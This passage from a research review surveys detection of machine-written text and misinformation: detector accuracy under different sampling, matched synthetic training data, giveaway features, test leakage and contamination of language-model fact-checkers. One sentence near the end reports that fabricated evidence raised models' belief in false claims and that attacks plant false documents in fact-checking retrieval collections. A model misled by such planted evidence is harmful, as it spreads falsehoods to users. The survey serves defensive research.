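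The sampling cutoff that made detection hardest was considerably lower for BERT-Large than for Grover-Large. The researchers suggest that BERT assigns different probabilities to words than Grover does, so it can't easily tell which ones Grover has excluded. If so, excluding more of the least likely words reduces drift without giving BERT much new evidence. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not directly show that any discriminator checks for these words. A reviewer of the paper by Zellers and colleagues remarked that its section on how a model tells human from machine text did not really explain it.

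Garcés Arias and colleagues have since found further evidence for the missing tail. They generated almost 1.9 million texts with six open models and gave their classifiers only two measurements of each text: how predictable its words were to a separate language model and how varied its word sequences were. The classifiers averaged an AUROC of about 0.97. A classifier trained only on text from the largest GPT-2 still averaged 0.949 on the newer models, almost the same as classifiers trained on those models' own output. Different generators therefore leave similar traces in their text when they sample in similar ways.

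Sampling mostly excludes words that carry meaning. When Garcés Arias and colleagues applied top-k sampling with k = 10 to three GPT-2 models, it ruled out 42% of the tokens in human-written content words (such as nouns and verbs), but only 12% of those in function words (such as "the" and "of").

They also tested whether excluding fewer words makes text harder to detect. For Qwen2-7B, a newer open model, sampling rules that kept more of the tail lowered the AUROC by as much as 0.16. For GPT-2 the results were mixed, and some of these rules made its text slightly easier to detect. The missing tail is probably one cause of detectability among others.

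### OpenAI's GPT-2 detector

OpenAI's experiments, reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), used text from all four sizes of GPT-2. The first detector was a simple classifier that added up weights for single words and pairs of neighbouring words, much like the hotel-review classifier of 2011. On text sampled at temperature 1 with no words excluded, its accuracy fell from 88% for the smallest model to 74% for the largest. Restricting each choice to the 40 most likely words (k = 40) raised accuracy to 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest, so even the largest model's output became easy to recognize from word counts.

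They also tried detection without any training examples. They used the largest GPT-2 to compute the total probability of each text, then classified the text as human or machine by comparing that number to a threshold. This was between 83% and 85% accurate on text sampled with k = 40, which was less accurate than counting words.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa worked best. The resulting classifier recognized text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI published this classifier, the GPT-2 Output Detector, and Gao and colleagues later used it on ChatGPT's abstracts. Its accuracy passed 90% only at about 100 tokens, or 70 English words. Training on excerpts of random length made it more accurate on short texts.

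Solaiman and colleagues then tested how well such a detector works on text from a different model size or sampling method. They trained versions of it on 12 kinds of text (four model sizes, each with three sampling methods) and tested every version on all 12. Each test used 5,000 human texts and 5,000 generated ones. The table shows two of the versions, both trained and tested on text from the largest GPT-2.

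| Sampling method in training | Tested on temperature 1 | Tested on top-k (k = 40) | Tested on top-p (p from 0.8 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| Top-p | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

The detector trained on top-k text was almost perfect on such text but no better than guessing on text sampled at temperature 1. It had probably learned that machine text lacks rare words, which isn't true of temperature 1 text because that sampling excludes no words. The top-p training texts were generated with values of p spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, so some excluded many unlikely words and others almost none. A detector trained on them could not rely on one fixed cut-off, which may be why it did well on text from all three sampling methods.

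Detectors trained on a large model's text worked well on text from smaller models, but those trained on a small model's text did worse on text from larger models. The best training text for a detector came from the strongest available generator with varied sampling.

Sampling methods that make generated text easier for software to detect can make it harder for people to detect. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) reports that discriminators trained and tested on top-k text were over 80% accurate on excerpts of 16 tokens. According to Solaiman and colleagues, human raters in the same study found top-k text harder to recognize than text from the other two sampling methods. Leaving out unlikely words, as top-k sampling does, removes mistakes a reader would notice but changes the word counts a classifier uses.

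Detectors remained sensitive to sampling settings after GPT-2. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) compared 37 combinations of settings and found that modest changes could reduce a leading detector's AUROC from nearly perfect to zero. An AUROC of zero is worse than guessing, because the detector scores every human text as more machine-like than every machine text.

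The GPT-2 Output Detector remained in use long after GPT-2 was out of date. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023) lists it among the detectors available to the public in early 2023 and excludes some rival services because they were probably copies of it. The detector also needs a carefully chosen threshold. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that on RAID, a large collection of test texts, the smaller version wrongly flagged 6.6% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and the larger version 2.9%. At 0.95, the rates were 3.4% and 0.25%.

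### Is a generator its own best detector?

Zellers and colleagues concluded that Grover was the best detector of its own text, and argued for releasing generators on that basis. Solaiman and colleagues' results partly contradict this. A fine-tuned RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text consistently more accurately than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of equal capacity, even though RoBERTa doesn't generate text in the same way as GPT-2 and divides words into different tokens.

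Grover may have succeeded as a detector partly because its discriminator and generator were nearly the same model. When they were the same size, both came from a single training run, the discriminator after 700,000 steps and the generator after 800,000. A reviewer of the paper by Zellers and colleagues questioned the claim that the two overlapped only minimally. But models of different sizes have separate weights, and Grover-Large was still better than GPT-2 and BERT-Large at detecting Grover-Mega's articles.

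Zellers and colleagues suggested another reason, which is that a discriminator has an advantage if it reads from left to right, the order in which the generator writes. The results in their table support this only weakly. GPT-2 also reads from left to right, but it beat BERT-Large by just two points on Grover-Mega's articles and lost to it on articles by the two smaller Grovers.

The training text seems to matter more. Grover-Large differs from the GPT-2 model of the same size mainly in that it was trained on news articles with their headlines and other fields. BERT also had extra training on news, but only for 50,000 steps.

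Another reviewer summed up the result as "it takes a thief to catch a thief" and expected a GPT-2 trained on the same news to be best at detecting its own output. The Grover paper did not test this with a second generator. OpenAI's comparison comes closest to such a test, and in it RoBERTa detected the generated text more accurately than the generator did. The two projects used different texts and sampling settings, so RoBERTa's 95% and Grover's 92% are not directly comparable, but together the results show that a generator is not always the best detector of its own text.

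Findings are mixed on how well detectors work on text from unfamiliar generators. *Real or Fake?* (2019) describes a discriminator as learning the "residual error" left after the generator's training, and tests discriminators on generators and text collections not used in their training. Solaiman and colleagues report that these discriminators transferred well between models of similar size trained on similar data, but much less well when the data differed. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues used one language model to identify text from another and found that shared training data and similar size were not critical. Small, partly trained models were the best general detectors, even for text from larger ones.

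A language model can also detect machine text without being trained as a classifier. One method asks the model to rewrite a text and measures how much it changes, assuming that a model changes machine text less than human text, and its own text least. Roy and colleagues used this method as a baseline for their New York Times dataset. It was 53% accurate at separating human from machine text, while labeling everything "machine" would have scored 86%. It named the correct generator 5% of the time, below the 17% expected from guessing among six. A score below chance may point to a fault in how they applied the method, so these results are only weak evidence against it.

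*Represented but misread* (2026) gives a better reason to doubt that chatbots recognize machine writing. It tested language models on students' chat messages and on machine-written messages that imitated a private group chat. Most models that had been through post-training, which turns a language model into an assistant, treated long words and a formal, noun-heavy style as signs of a machine. But the machine messages in this collection were less noun-heavy than the students' messages. Most of the base models, which had no post-training, relied less on those signs. One possible explanation is that the models learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing, but the study could not test this.

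A generator is mainly useful to a detector builder for the examples it can produce. OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier became accurate by training on GPT-2's output, without using GPT-2's internal probabilities.

### Matching each human text with a machine one

Developers of the leading commercial detectors of 2025 and 2026 also train them on generated text, which they take care to match to the human text. If a company collected human restaurant reviews and had a model write others without matching them, the two sets could differ in subject, length and sophistication. A detector could then learn those differences instead of the differences between human and machine writing.

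*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes one solution. For each human text, a language model writes a "synthetic mirror" on the same subject and of about the same length. The mirror of a three-star review, for example, is another three-star review of the same business. Sometimes the model continues from the original's opening sentences, which also brings the style closer. Emi and Spero remove introductory remarks that only a chatbot would make, and they use human texts from 2021 or earlier so that few unlabeled machine texts get into the human class.

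Adding more pairs at random soon stopped helping. Accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 examples for each kind of text, such as news or reviews, and did not get above 98% even with a million examples in all. Most pairs were too easy to teach the detector anything new, so Emi and Spero searched for difficult ones:

1. They trained a detector on 360,000 human texts and mirrors.
2. They ran it on a pool of millions of human texts and collected those that it wrongly flagged.
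3. They generated a mirror for each of these, added both versions to the training set and trained again.
4. They repeated the process until the detector stopped improving.

The mirrors matter here as well, because if the researchers had added only the wrongly flagged texts, the detector could have learned that their subjects always indicate a human writer. On human texts kept out of the process, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. On reviews, the largest pool of human texts, it fell from 1.81% to 0.02%. A version that had never trained on email wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails. *DAMAGE* (2025) uses the same procedure for a later detector and reports that it further reduced false positives and caught more machine text.

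The detector GPTZero has a training database of about 28 million documents. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes three main classes: human, AI and mixed. The AI class has a subclass for human texts that a model has polished, so the detector can report polishing separately from full generation. To produce examples, the researchers have a language model edit human texts and discard results that differ too little or too much from the original. Nearly unchanged texts would teach the detector to flag human writing, and completely changed ones would be much like any other machine text. In a test on 4,631 polished texts, GPTZero classified 90% as polished and 4% as human.

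For their main comparison, Adam and colleagues took 1,000 human texts of each of five kinds and generated 1,000 counterparts with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. The table shows the share of machine texts each detector caught. The commercial detectors used their own thresholds, and the researchers set Binoculars' threshold to allow 1% false positives.

| Kind of text | GPTZero | Pangram | Originality | Binoculars |
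|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 99.2% | 87.2% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Creative writing | 97.4% | 96.0% | 92.1% | 22.4% |
| Essays | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 41.9% |
| Paper reviews | 99.7% | 97.2% | 94.9% | 1.8% |
| Product reviews | 98.3% | 88.8% | 82.6% | 1.2% |

GPTZero's false positive rate was below 1% for every kind of text. Pangram's published figures imply no false positives for four of the five kinds, so a stricter threshold may partly explain why it missed more machine text. Each company did best in its own tests. In Emi and Spero's 2024 comparison, Pangram was 99% accurate and GPTZero missed 10% of the machine texts. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a standard test set makes it possible to choose favourable data.

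Binoculars had done best among existing detectors on peer reviews written by earlier models, but it caught almost nothing in three of the five categories. Adam and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on older open models, whose probabilities no longer match how current generators write.

Current detectors seem to depend heavily on the style that models acquire in post-training. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings, and detectors flagged the post-trained versions' text more often. Neither drift nor a missing tail alone explains this difference, because both kinds of model generate text one token at a time.

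A detector that has learned this style may miss machine text without it. Adam and colleagues list text from older and weaker models such as GPT-2 as a weakness of detectors like theirs. Garcés Arias and colleagues' classifier transferred from GPT-2 to newer models, but it used only two general measures of predictability and variety. A commercial detector trained on far more data can learn much more specific features of current chatbots that did not exist when GPT-2 came out.

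## Giveaway features and contaminated tests

Emi and Spero match each human text with a machine-written one because a detector will use any difference between the two classes, even an accidental one. An accidental difference that predicts the label is called a giveaway feature, and relying on one is called shortcut learning. When researchers split one collection into training and test sets, both usually contain the same giveaway features, so the detector scores well and the test doesn't reveal the problem. Test leakage, an overlap between a detector's training and test data, can also make scores too high.

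### "Did not" in FEVER

In FEVER, a detector has to check claims against Wikipedia, so the claim alone should rarely be enough to choose the right label. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims alone. It chose correctly among three labels 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. That was only about 8 points behind the leading system that used evidence.

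Much of this came from the way annotators had made claims false, which was often to negate them. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 90% for "yet to" and 88% for "failed to". To find such phrases, the researchers ranked word pairs by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log[p(l | w) / p(l)]

Here p(w, l) is the share of all word pairs in the data that are w and appear in a claim with label l. The logarithm compares how common the label is among claims containing w with how common it is overall. A word pair that occurs only once, in a refuted claim, predicts that claim's label perfectly but ranks low because p(w, l) is tiny.

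BERT might also have learned some of the answers from Wikipedia, which was part of its training data. To check whether such knowledge mattered, the researchers trained a simpler classifier twice. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large text collection and 54.1% with random ones, so background knowledge explained little of its success.

They then built a test in which the claim alone gives nothing away. For each of 239 original pairs of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair stating a contrary fact, and combined the two pairs in all four ways:

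| | Evidence calls Tim Roth English | Evidence calls Tim Roth American |
|---|---|---|
| "Tim Roth is an English actor." | Supported | Refuted |
| "Tim Roth is an American actor." | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim in the new test appears equally often with each label, so a detector that ignores the evidence can only guess. A BERT classifier trained on FEVER with evidence fell from 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the new test. Two other systems fell to 58.7% and 55.9%. The researchers had changed only the test, so BERT's training data still contained the giveaway phrases. The Next Web's *MIT researchers unveil new system to improve fake news detection* instead describes the fall as the result of debiasing FEVER.

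Schuster and colleagues next gave more weight to training claims in which a giveaway phrase appeared with an unexpected label. After this weighting, refuted claims made up 35% of those containing "did not", down from 83% and about what chance would give with three labels. BERT's accuracy rose only to 61.6% on the new test and slipped to 84.6% on the old one. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists a best result of 66.3%, from another team's method.

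The phrases may not explain the whole fall, because the new evidence often contradicts reality. A model could score lower because it has learned from Wikipedia that Tim Roth is English.

### Numbered recipes in RAID

Datasets for machine-text detectors have giveaway features too, even when their builders take care to vary the text. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) starts with up to 2,000 human-written documents of each of eight kinds: scientific abstracts, books, news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia articles. Eleven language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, each wrote counterparts with two or four sampling settings, giving 34 machine versions of every human document. Disguised copies brought the total to over six million texts.

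*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition based on RAID, in which nine teams submitted 23 detectors. The organizers wanted to know whether one detector could handle many familiar models and kinds of text, so every model and kind of text in the test also appeared in the training data. The test consisted of 200 human documents of each kind and all their machine versions. The organizers did not publish the test, so entrants could neither train on its machine texts nor look up the labels.

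For each detector and each kind of text, the organizers chose the threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts, then measured the share of machine texts caught. On undisguised texts, a detector from the company Leidos caught 99.4%, Pangram's caught 99.3%, Binoculars caught 79.0%, and OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector caught 55.7%. On disguised texts, the Leidos and Pangram detectors each caught 97.7%.

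The top results, labeled accuracies in the paper's abstract, are actually true positive rates at a setting that flags one human text in 20 as machine-written. The organizers also set the thresholds using the test's own human texts, which a user checking unlabeled documents could not do.

Recipes were the easiest kind of text to classify on average, followed by abstracts. The organizers found that all the generated recipes had numbered steps and none of the human ones did. In their example of an abstract, the human version had regular line breaks and the generated one had none. They removed the most obvious of these differences and trained RoBERTa separately on the original and cleaned data. It scored 92.67 with the original data and 89.67 with the cleaned data. The organizers could not tell whether such features explained the competition's high scores, and the test covers only the features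 they noticed.

A hypothetical test of 100 human and 100 generated recipes shows what one giveaway feature can do. Eighty of the generated recipes have numbered steps, and none of the human ones do. A detector flags every numbered recipe and classifies the rest by their wording, with 60% accuracy. If researchers then remove the numbering, the detector has to classify all 200 recipes by their wording.

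| | With numbering | Without numbering |
|---|---|---|
| Generated recipes caught | 92 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Human recipes wrongly flagged | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 60% |

The numbering added 16 points to the detector's accuracy. But on a website where people number their steps too, the detector would flag every human recipe, and its accuracy would drop to 46%, worse than guessing.

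The result also depends on whether the researchers retrain the detector. Schuster and colleagues ran the same detector on a changed test, which measures how much it had relied on the giveaway phrases. Dugan and colleagues retrained on cleaned data, which measures how well a detector can do without the feature. A retrained detector can learn to use other differences, so RAID's 3-point drop does not mean that its giveaway features mattered less than FEVER's.

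### A survey of detection datasets

Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024), in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, looked for such problems in data from seven competitions and eight research collections. The competitions included DAGPap22, and the research collections included OpenAI's published GPT-2 output. From each test set they took 1,000 texts, half of them machine-written, and applied four kinds of test:

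- **Dimension:** they converted the texts into points in a mathematical space and estimated how many independent directions the points spread in. If human and machine texts differ clearly on this measure, they are easy to separate.
- **Synonyms:** they replaced each word with a synonym with a probability of 70%, and compared how far this moved the human and machine texts in such a space.
- **Sentence order:** they rearranged 70% of the sentences and made the same comparison.
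- **Detectors:** they ran mDeBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned on each dataset, and two detectors that need no training, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT.

The detectors' F1 scores varied widely:

| Dataset | mDeBERTa (trained) | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 (answers by people and ChatGPT) | 0.998 | 0.931 | 0.972 |
| GPT-2 output | 0.972 | 0.495 | 0.412 |
| DAGPap22 | 0.968 | 0.333 | 0.562 |
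| MAGE (texts of many kinds) | 0.835 | 0.632 | 0.654 |

All three detectors did well on HC3. On DAGPap22, only the trained detector did well, as one would expect if it had learned something peculiar to that dataset, such as the stock phrases that open many of its machine summaries. However, Binoculars also scored far below its developers' published results on similar text. Part of that gap may come from the setup, because Gritsai and colleagues ran it with a one-billion-parameter model, while the RAID organizers used a seven-billion-parameter model.

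Gritsai and colleagues concluded that every dataset failed at least one of their tests and that none could be used to evaluate detectors reliably. They set no pass mark, so this conclusion rests on their judgment of the scores. The dimension measure also doesn't work well on short texts, and they discarded its results for three of the datasets.

A more basic problem is that these tests count any difference between a dataset's human and machine texts against it, even though a detector needs some difference to work. The scores show how easily the two classes can be separated, but not whether the cause is an accident, like the numbered recipes, or a lasting trait of machine writing, like the shortage of rare words.

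### Overlap between training and test

Human texts are a common source of leakage because dataset builders take them from public collections. The RAID competition gave entrants links to the sources of its human documents, since the training data had about 40 machine texts for every human one, so some detectors may have trained on human texts from the hidden test. A detector that has memorized those texts gives them very low scores, which lowers the threshold for a 5% false positive rate and lets the detector catch more machine texts. Dugan and colleagues think this probably did not matter, because the test used only a tiny share of the public documents.

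Near-duplicates cause leakage when versions of the same text appear in both the training and test sets. A random split of RAID might have put most of the 34 machine versions of a news story into training and the rest into the test, so a detector could have done well by recognizing the story. RAID instead kept each human document and all its versions on the same side of the split, and checked for duplicates. Toth and colleagues' emails include six rewrites of each original, so they need the same treatment.

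The third overlap is in the generator. A detector trained and tested on text from the same models may have learned only patterns specific to those models. Dugan and colleagues allowed this overlap deliberately, arguing that most of the text a commercial detector receives is likely to come from a few popular models. This is a reasonable test of how a detector handles known models, but they warn that a high score does not imply success with new ones. Their argument also holds only while the list of models is current, and RAID's models all date from 2023 or earlier.

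### Models that already know the answer

A language model used as a misinformation detector may have seen the test claims during its original training. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) notes that test builders usually take claims from fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact and Snopes. Developers train language models on web pages that may include those sites' verdicts. A model that has memorized a verdict can answer correctly without weighing evidence, which helps when an old rumour returns but not when a new one appears.

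Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, deliberately contaminated models to measure the effect. They used LIAR2, a collection of about 23,000 statements that fact-checkers had rated on a six-point scale. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, originally gave the right rating 29.2% of the time. This rose to 32.9% with further training on related material, 34.5% with training on the statements without their ratings, and 51.3% with the ratings included.

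To detect contamination, the researchers replaced the names in each statement with invented ones and added a line of background. For example, "Trump" became "Wannetta", described as an American politician. A model that bases its answer on the content should give the same answer after the change. The most contaminated version of Qwen lost 21 points, and 64% of its answers changed. But the original model also lost 5.7 points, and 39% of its answers changed. The researchers could not rule out that the original model had already been trained on some of the statements, or that the new names had altered their meaning.

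Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, combined this name swap with two tests on new material:

1. **New stories:** people write true and false stories that no model has seen. In the experiment, the researchers wrote 100 of each themselves, in the style of recent PolitiFact items.
2. **Live claims:** every six hours for a week, a program collected posts on current topics from X, formerly Twitter, and GPT-4o mini turned them into claims. The tested model judged each claim with the help of ten web pages, and the labels came from fact-checkers days later. The score is the share of correct answers multiplied by the share of answers that cite at least three sources.
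3. **Name swap:** the model judges LIAR2 statements with and without the real names.

The final score is the average of the first two results, multiplied by 1 plus the change in accuracy after the name swap. The best of 17 models, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 0.718 on the new stories and 0.878 on the live claims, an average of 0.798. Its accuracy fell by 0.012 when the names changed, so its final score was 0.798 × 0.988, or 0.788.

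Xu and Yan then trained GPT-4o mini on the test material and its labels. Its score rose from 0.40 to 0.52 on the new stories and from 0.62 to 0.85 on the live claims. The name-swap result went from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 0.18, and the final score rose only from 0.53 to 0.56. They take this as evidence that the method resists contamination. But both main results were inflated, and the penalty happened to cancel most of the gain. The formula does not guarantee that this would happen with another model.

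The live claims are better protected than this experiment suggests, because in normal use a model judges them before anyone could have trained it on them. But X does not allow the researchers to republish its posts, so other teams have to collect their own claims and cannot repeat the exact test.

*LiveFact* is meant to solve this with a public test whose claims about recent news change every month. A model judges each claim three times, using the evidence available three days before the event, on the day, and three days after. Xu and colleagues score the answers against both the eventual truth and the verdict the evidence supported at the time, which was often "ambiguous".

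With the earliest evidence, Qwen3-32B matched the eventual truth for 45% of claims and the answer the evidence supported for 83%. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 84% on the second measure. Llama-3.3-70B also matched the eventual truth for 45% of claims, but it matched the supported answer for only 24%, because it tended to give firm verdicts without enough evidence. Qwen3-235B had the highest average over all dates and measures, at 72.4%, just ahead of GPT-5.1 at 72.0%.

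Each month's claims can still end up in the training data of later models, so *LiveFact* also uses the name swap. In a trial, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B on the test's answers, and its accuracy with the latest evidence rose from 77.0% to 99.9%. Swapping the names lowered it to 84.8%. The drop exposed the contamination, but the score was still well above the original 77.0%, so it did not reflect the model's real ability.

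Tests that use new claims can also be contaminated. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) compared an established fact-checking dataset with claims from the last quarter of 2025. All six models tested showed less contamination on the newer claims, but some remained because models can settle many of them using older knowledge. For instance, a new post claiming that a vaccine contains microchips can be checked without new evidence. According to the paper, contamination affected F1 scores by up to 11.34 points and distorted the ranking of systems.

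### Checks and what they miss

Different checks find different faults in a dataset. For example, FEVER passed Thibault and colleagues' test for single words that predict the label too well, even though word pairs such as "did not" gave away many labels.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the claim without its evidence | Labels that the claim alone predicts | Giveaway features in the evidence |
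| Count phrases by label | Telltale words and phrases | Formatting, and patterns spread over a whole text |
| Read samples of both classes side by side | Visible differences, such as numbered steps | Small differences in word frequency |
| Remove a feature and train again | How much a known feature adds to the score | Features nobody has noticed |
| Pair each claim with evidence for and against it | Detectors that ignore the evidence | Shortcuts in how claim and evidence match, such as shared words |
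| Alter both classes and compare the effect | Datasets whose classes separate unusually easily | Whether the cause is accidental |
| Search for duplicates across the split | Copied texts | Paraphrases, and texts in a language model's undisclosed training data |
| Swap the names | Verdicts that depend on who is involved | Memorized facts that don't depend on a name |
| Use claims newer than the model | Reliance on memorized verdicts | New claims that old knowledge can settle |

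A bad result on the first check also needs interpreting, because the text paired with a claim may not be evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) applied the check to FEVER and two collections of real-world claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus. On FEVER, RoBERTa was 61.5% accurate with the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence. On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, it did better with the claim alone than with the accompanying sentence. Those sentences were not evidence for or against the claims, so a detector had little to gain from reading them.

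## Whether detectors trained this way work on real cases

A detector's score on a dataset without giveaway features or test leakage is fair, but only for text like that in the dataset. In everyday use, a detector also has to classify true articles written by machines, false articles written by people, and text from models released after it was trained.

### True and false text from the same model

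Ott and colleagues' hotel-review classifier could work because people write differently when they lie. Researchers call the use of such differences stylometry. A language model does not try to hide a lie, so its true and false sentences may look alike. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, using a dataset in which a machine wrote both the true and the false text.

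The researchers started with CNN articles that came with questions about their content. Grover answered each question, and the researchers added its answer to the end of the article and removed the sentence that contained the correct answer. They discarded the 29% of Grover's answers that made no sense and labeled the rest by hand, marking an answer as fake if it contained at least one false statement. For example, when asked who had appealed for dialogue in a dispute over Argentine grain taxes, Grover named an opponent of the president instead of the president herself.

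The detector was the largest Grover discriminator, fine-tuned on examples from this dataset. It classified 71% of the answers correctly, while always choosing the more common label would have scored 51%. Some of that success probably came from length, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. A classifier that used only length scored 56%, and the detector's accuracy fell to 62% when the false answers had at most ten words. Accuracy rose to 83% when the researchers used human-written answers as the real class, so that the task was to recognize machine writing.

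A single machine-written sentence can be enough for a detector to recognize. Schuster and colleagues also had GPT-2 add text to the first 500 words of New York Times articles, and the fine-tuned discriminator recognized the extended articles with 95% accuracy even when GPT-2 had added only one sentence. Without such examples in its training, it scored 37%. The detector was much worse, however, at judging whether a machine-written sentence was true.

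For a second dataset, the researchers reversed a few statements in New York Times articles by adding and deleting "not" or "no" equally often. The detector was 53% accurate when an article had two changes and 65% accurate when it had six or ten. People wrote almost every word of these articles, so this test is weak evidence about the style of language models, but it does show that changing a fact can leave the style almost untouched. Human readers, who saw the negations highlighted, accepted 91% of the original articles and caught 59% of the articles with two changes. Some of their apparent mistakes may be labeling errors, because the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of the altered articles they accepted.

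Looking things up helped far more than studying the style. A volunteer who judged about 100 of Grover's answers from the text alone had an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. A second volunteer, who could consult other sources, reached 0.84. This compares only two people, but neither could have learned from an answer's wording who appealed for dialogue in Argentina.

### Detectors that treat machine writing as false

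Schuster and colleagues built their dataset so that a detector could not tell whether a text was true from whether a person or a machine wrote it. Most training sets for misinformation detectors are not built this way. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten detectors on true celebrity news written by people and an equal amount of false news, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The detector based on RoBERTa-large caught 99.9% of the machine-written fakes and 78% of the human-written ones.

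The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. The same detector labeled only 24% of these paraphrases as true, and the other nine labeled between 31% and 58% as true. The detectors were trained on data with machine writing only in the false class, so they had learned to treat it as a sign of falsehood.

The remedy was to add paraphrased true articles to the training data. The RoBERTa detector then accepted 91% of such articles as true and caught 84% of the human-written fakes. All ten detectors improved on both measures for celebrity news. However, the published comparison does not include the effect on true articles written by people, which a newspaper would most want to protect from being flagged as fake.

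A follow-up by Su and colleagues fills this gap by varying the share of machine-written articles in training and testing the same kind of detector on true and false articles written by humans and by machines. The table shows how many articles in each of these four groups the detector classified correctly.

| Machine-written share of false training articles | Machine-written share of true training articles | True, by people | True, by machine | False, by people | False, by machine |
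|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84% | 80% | 78% | 85% |
| 33% | 0% | 77% | 22% | 80% | over 99% |
| 50% | 0% | 81% | 19% | 75% | over 99% |
| 67% | 0% | 84% | 18% | 69% | over 99% |
| 100% | 0% | 98% | 20% | 12% | over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 87% | 84% | over 99% |

The third and last rows show the remedy's drawback. Making half of the true training articles machine-written raised accuracy on machine-written true articles from 19% to 87%, but the detector wrongly flagged a third of human-written true articles, up from about a fifth. It probably also had fewer human-written true articles to learn from, and a larger training set might reduce these errors.

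The first row is more surprising because the detector trained without any machine-written articles had the most balanced performance of all, and it caught 85% of the machine-written fakes. Su and colleagues therefore recommend training only on human-written news when the mix of articles the detector will face is unknown. When the mix is known, they advise using a smaller share of machine-written news in training than the detector will face in use.

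Their advice changes for news on unfamiliar subjects, where they favour adding machine-written articles of both kinds. They base this on a test with political news, in which the mixed detector lost less accuracy than the one trained on human text. But the mixed detector was also less accurate to begin with. On true articles by people, its accuracy fell from 67% to 22%, while the other detector's fell from 84% to 31%. The mixed detector did better on the three other groups. The political test set is small, with 97 fakes of each kind, and some of its true articles are extremely long, which may have lowered both detectors' accuracy.

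Another possibility is to use separate detectors. *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (2024) reports that every detector it tested improved when the researchers left human-written fakes out of the training data, and suggests training different models for different kinds of fake news. This approach requires a way to choose the detector for each article. Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025), in *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, tried a two-stage system that first classified an article as human- or machine-written and then as real or fake. Its F1 fell from 0.787 to 0.692 when they added generated articles to its training data.

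Schuster and colleagues recommended testing detectors on machine-written text labeled as true or false, and relying less on style and more on evidence or on information such as an article's source and how it spreads. Evidence can also be faked, and when Wan and colleagues gave language models fabricated evidence for false claims, the models' average belief scores for those claims rose by 93%. Wei and colleagues describe attacks that plant false documents in the collections that fact-checking systems search, and they list verification with auditable human involvement among the field's open problems.

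### Adding generated articles to real ones

Few developers would train a misinformation detector on generated fakes alone if they had human-written ones. It is more useful to know whether adding generated articles to a real collection helps, and how many to add. Huang and colleagues' partly false articles improved detection of human-written fakes by a few points, from a very low starting level.

Tong, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Generate First, Then Sample*, report much larger gains. They used two datasets, GossipCop (celebrity news in English) and Weibo21 (posts from the Chinese social network Weibo). For each false item in the training data, a language model wrote a paraphrase, an expanded version and a version in the tone of an official news report. All three were meant to keep the original's meaning.

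A second program learned how many fakes to use. It could choose between 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 fakes for each real item. After training the detector for a round with one of these ratios, it received a reward based on the detector's results on separate validation data:

reward = α × accuracy + β × macro F1

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores on real and fake news, so a detector can't earn a high reward by doing well only on the more common class. The program settled on 0.5 fakes per real item for GossipCop and 1.5 for Weibo21. Tong and colleagues suspect the higher ratio is due to Weibo's informal language.

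The table shows the F1 on fake news.

| | GossipCop | Weibo21 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.615 | 0.737 |
| Best earlier method | 0.712 | 0.796 |
| Tong and colleagues' full method | 0.883 | 0.884 |
| The same without the learned ratio | 0.831 | 0.786 |
| The same without generated fakes | 0.732 | 0.615 |

The last row may exaggerate the contribution of the generated fakes, which appears to be most of the gain. Without them, the method did much worse on Weibo21 than plain BERT, which doesn't use generated text either, so something else probably went wrong in that version.

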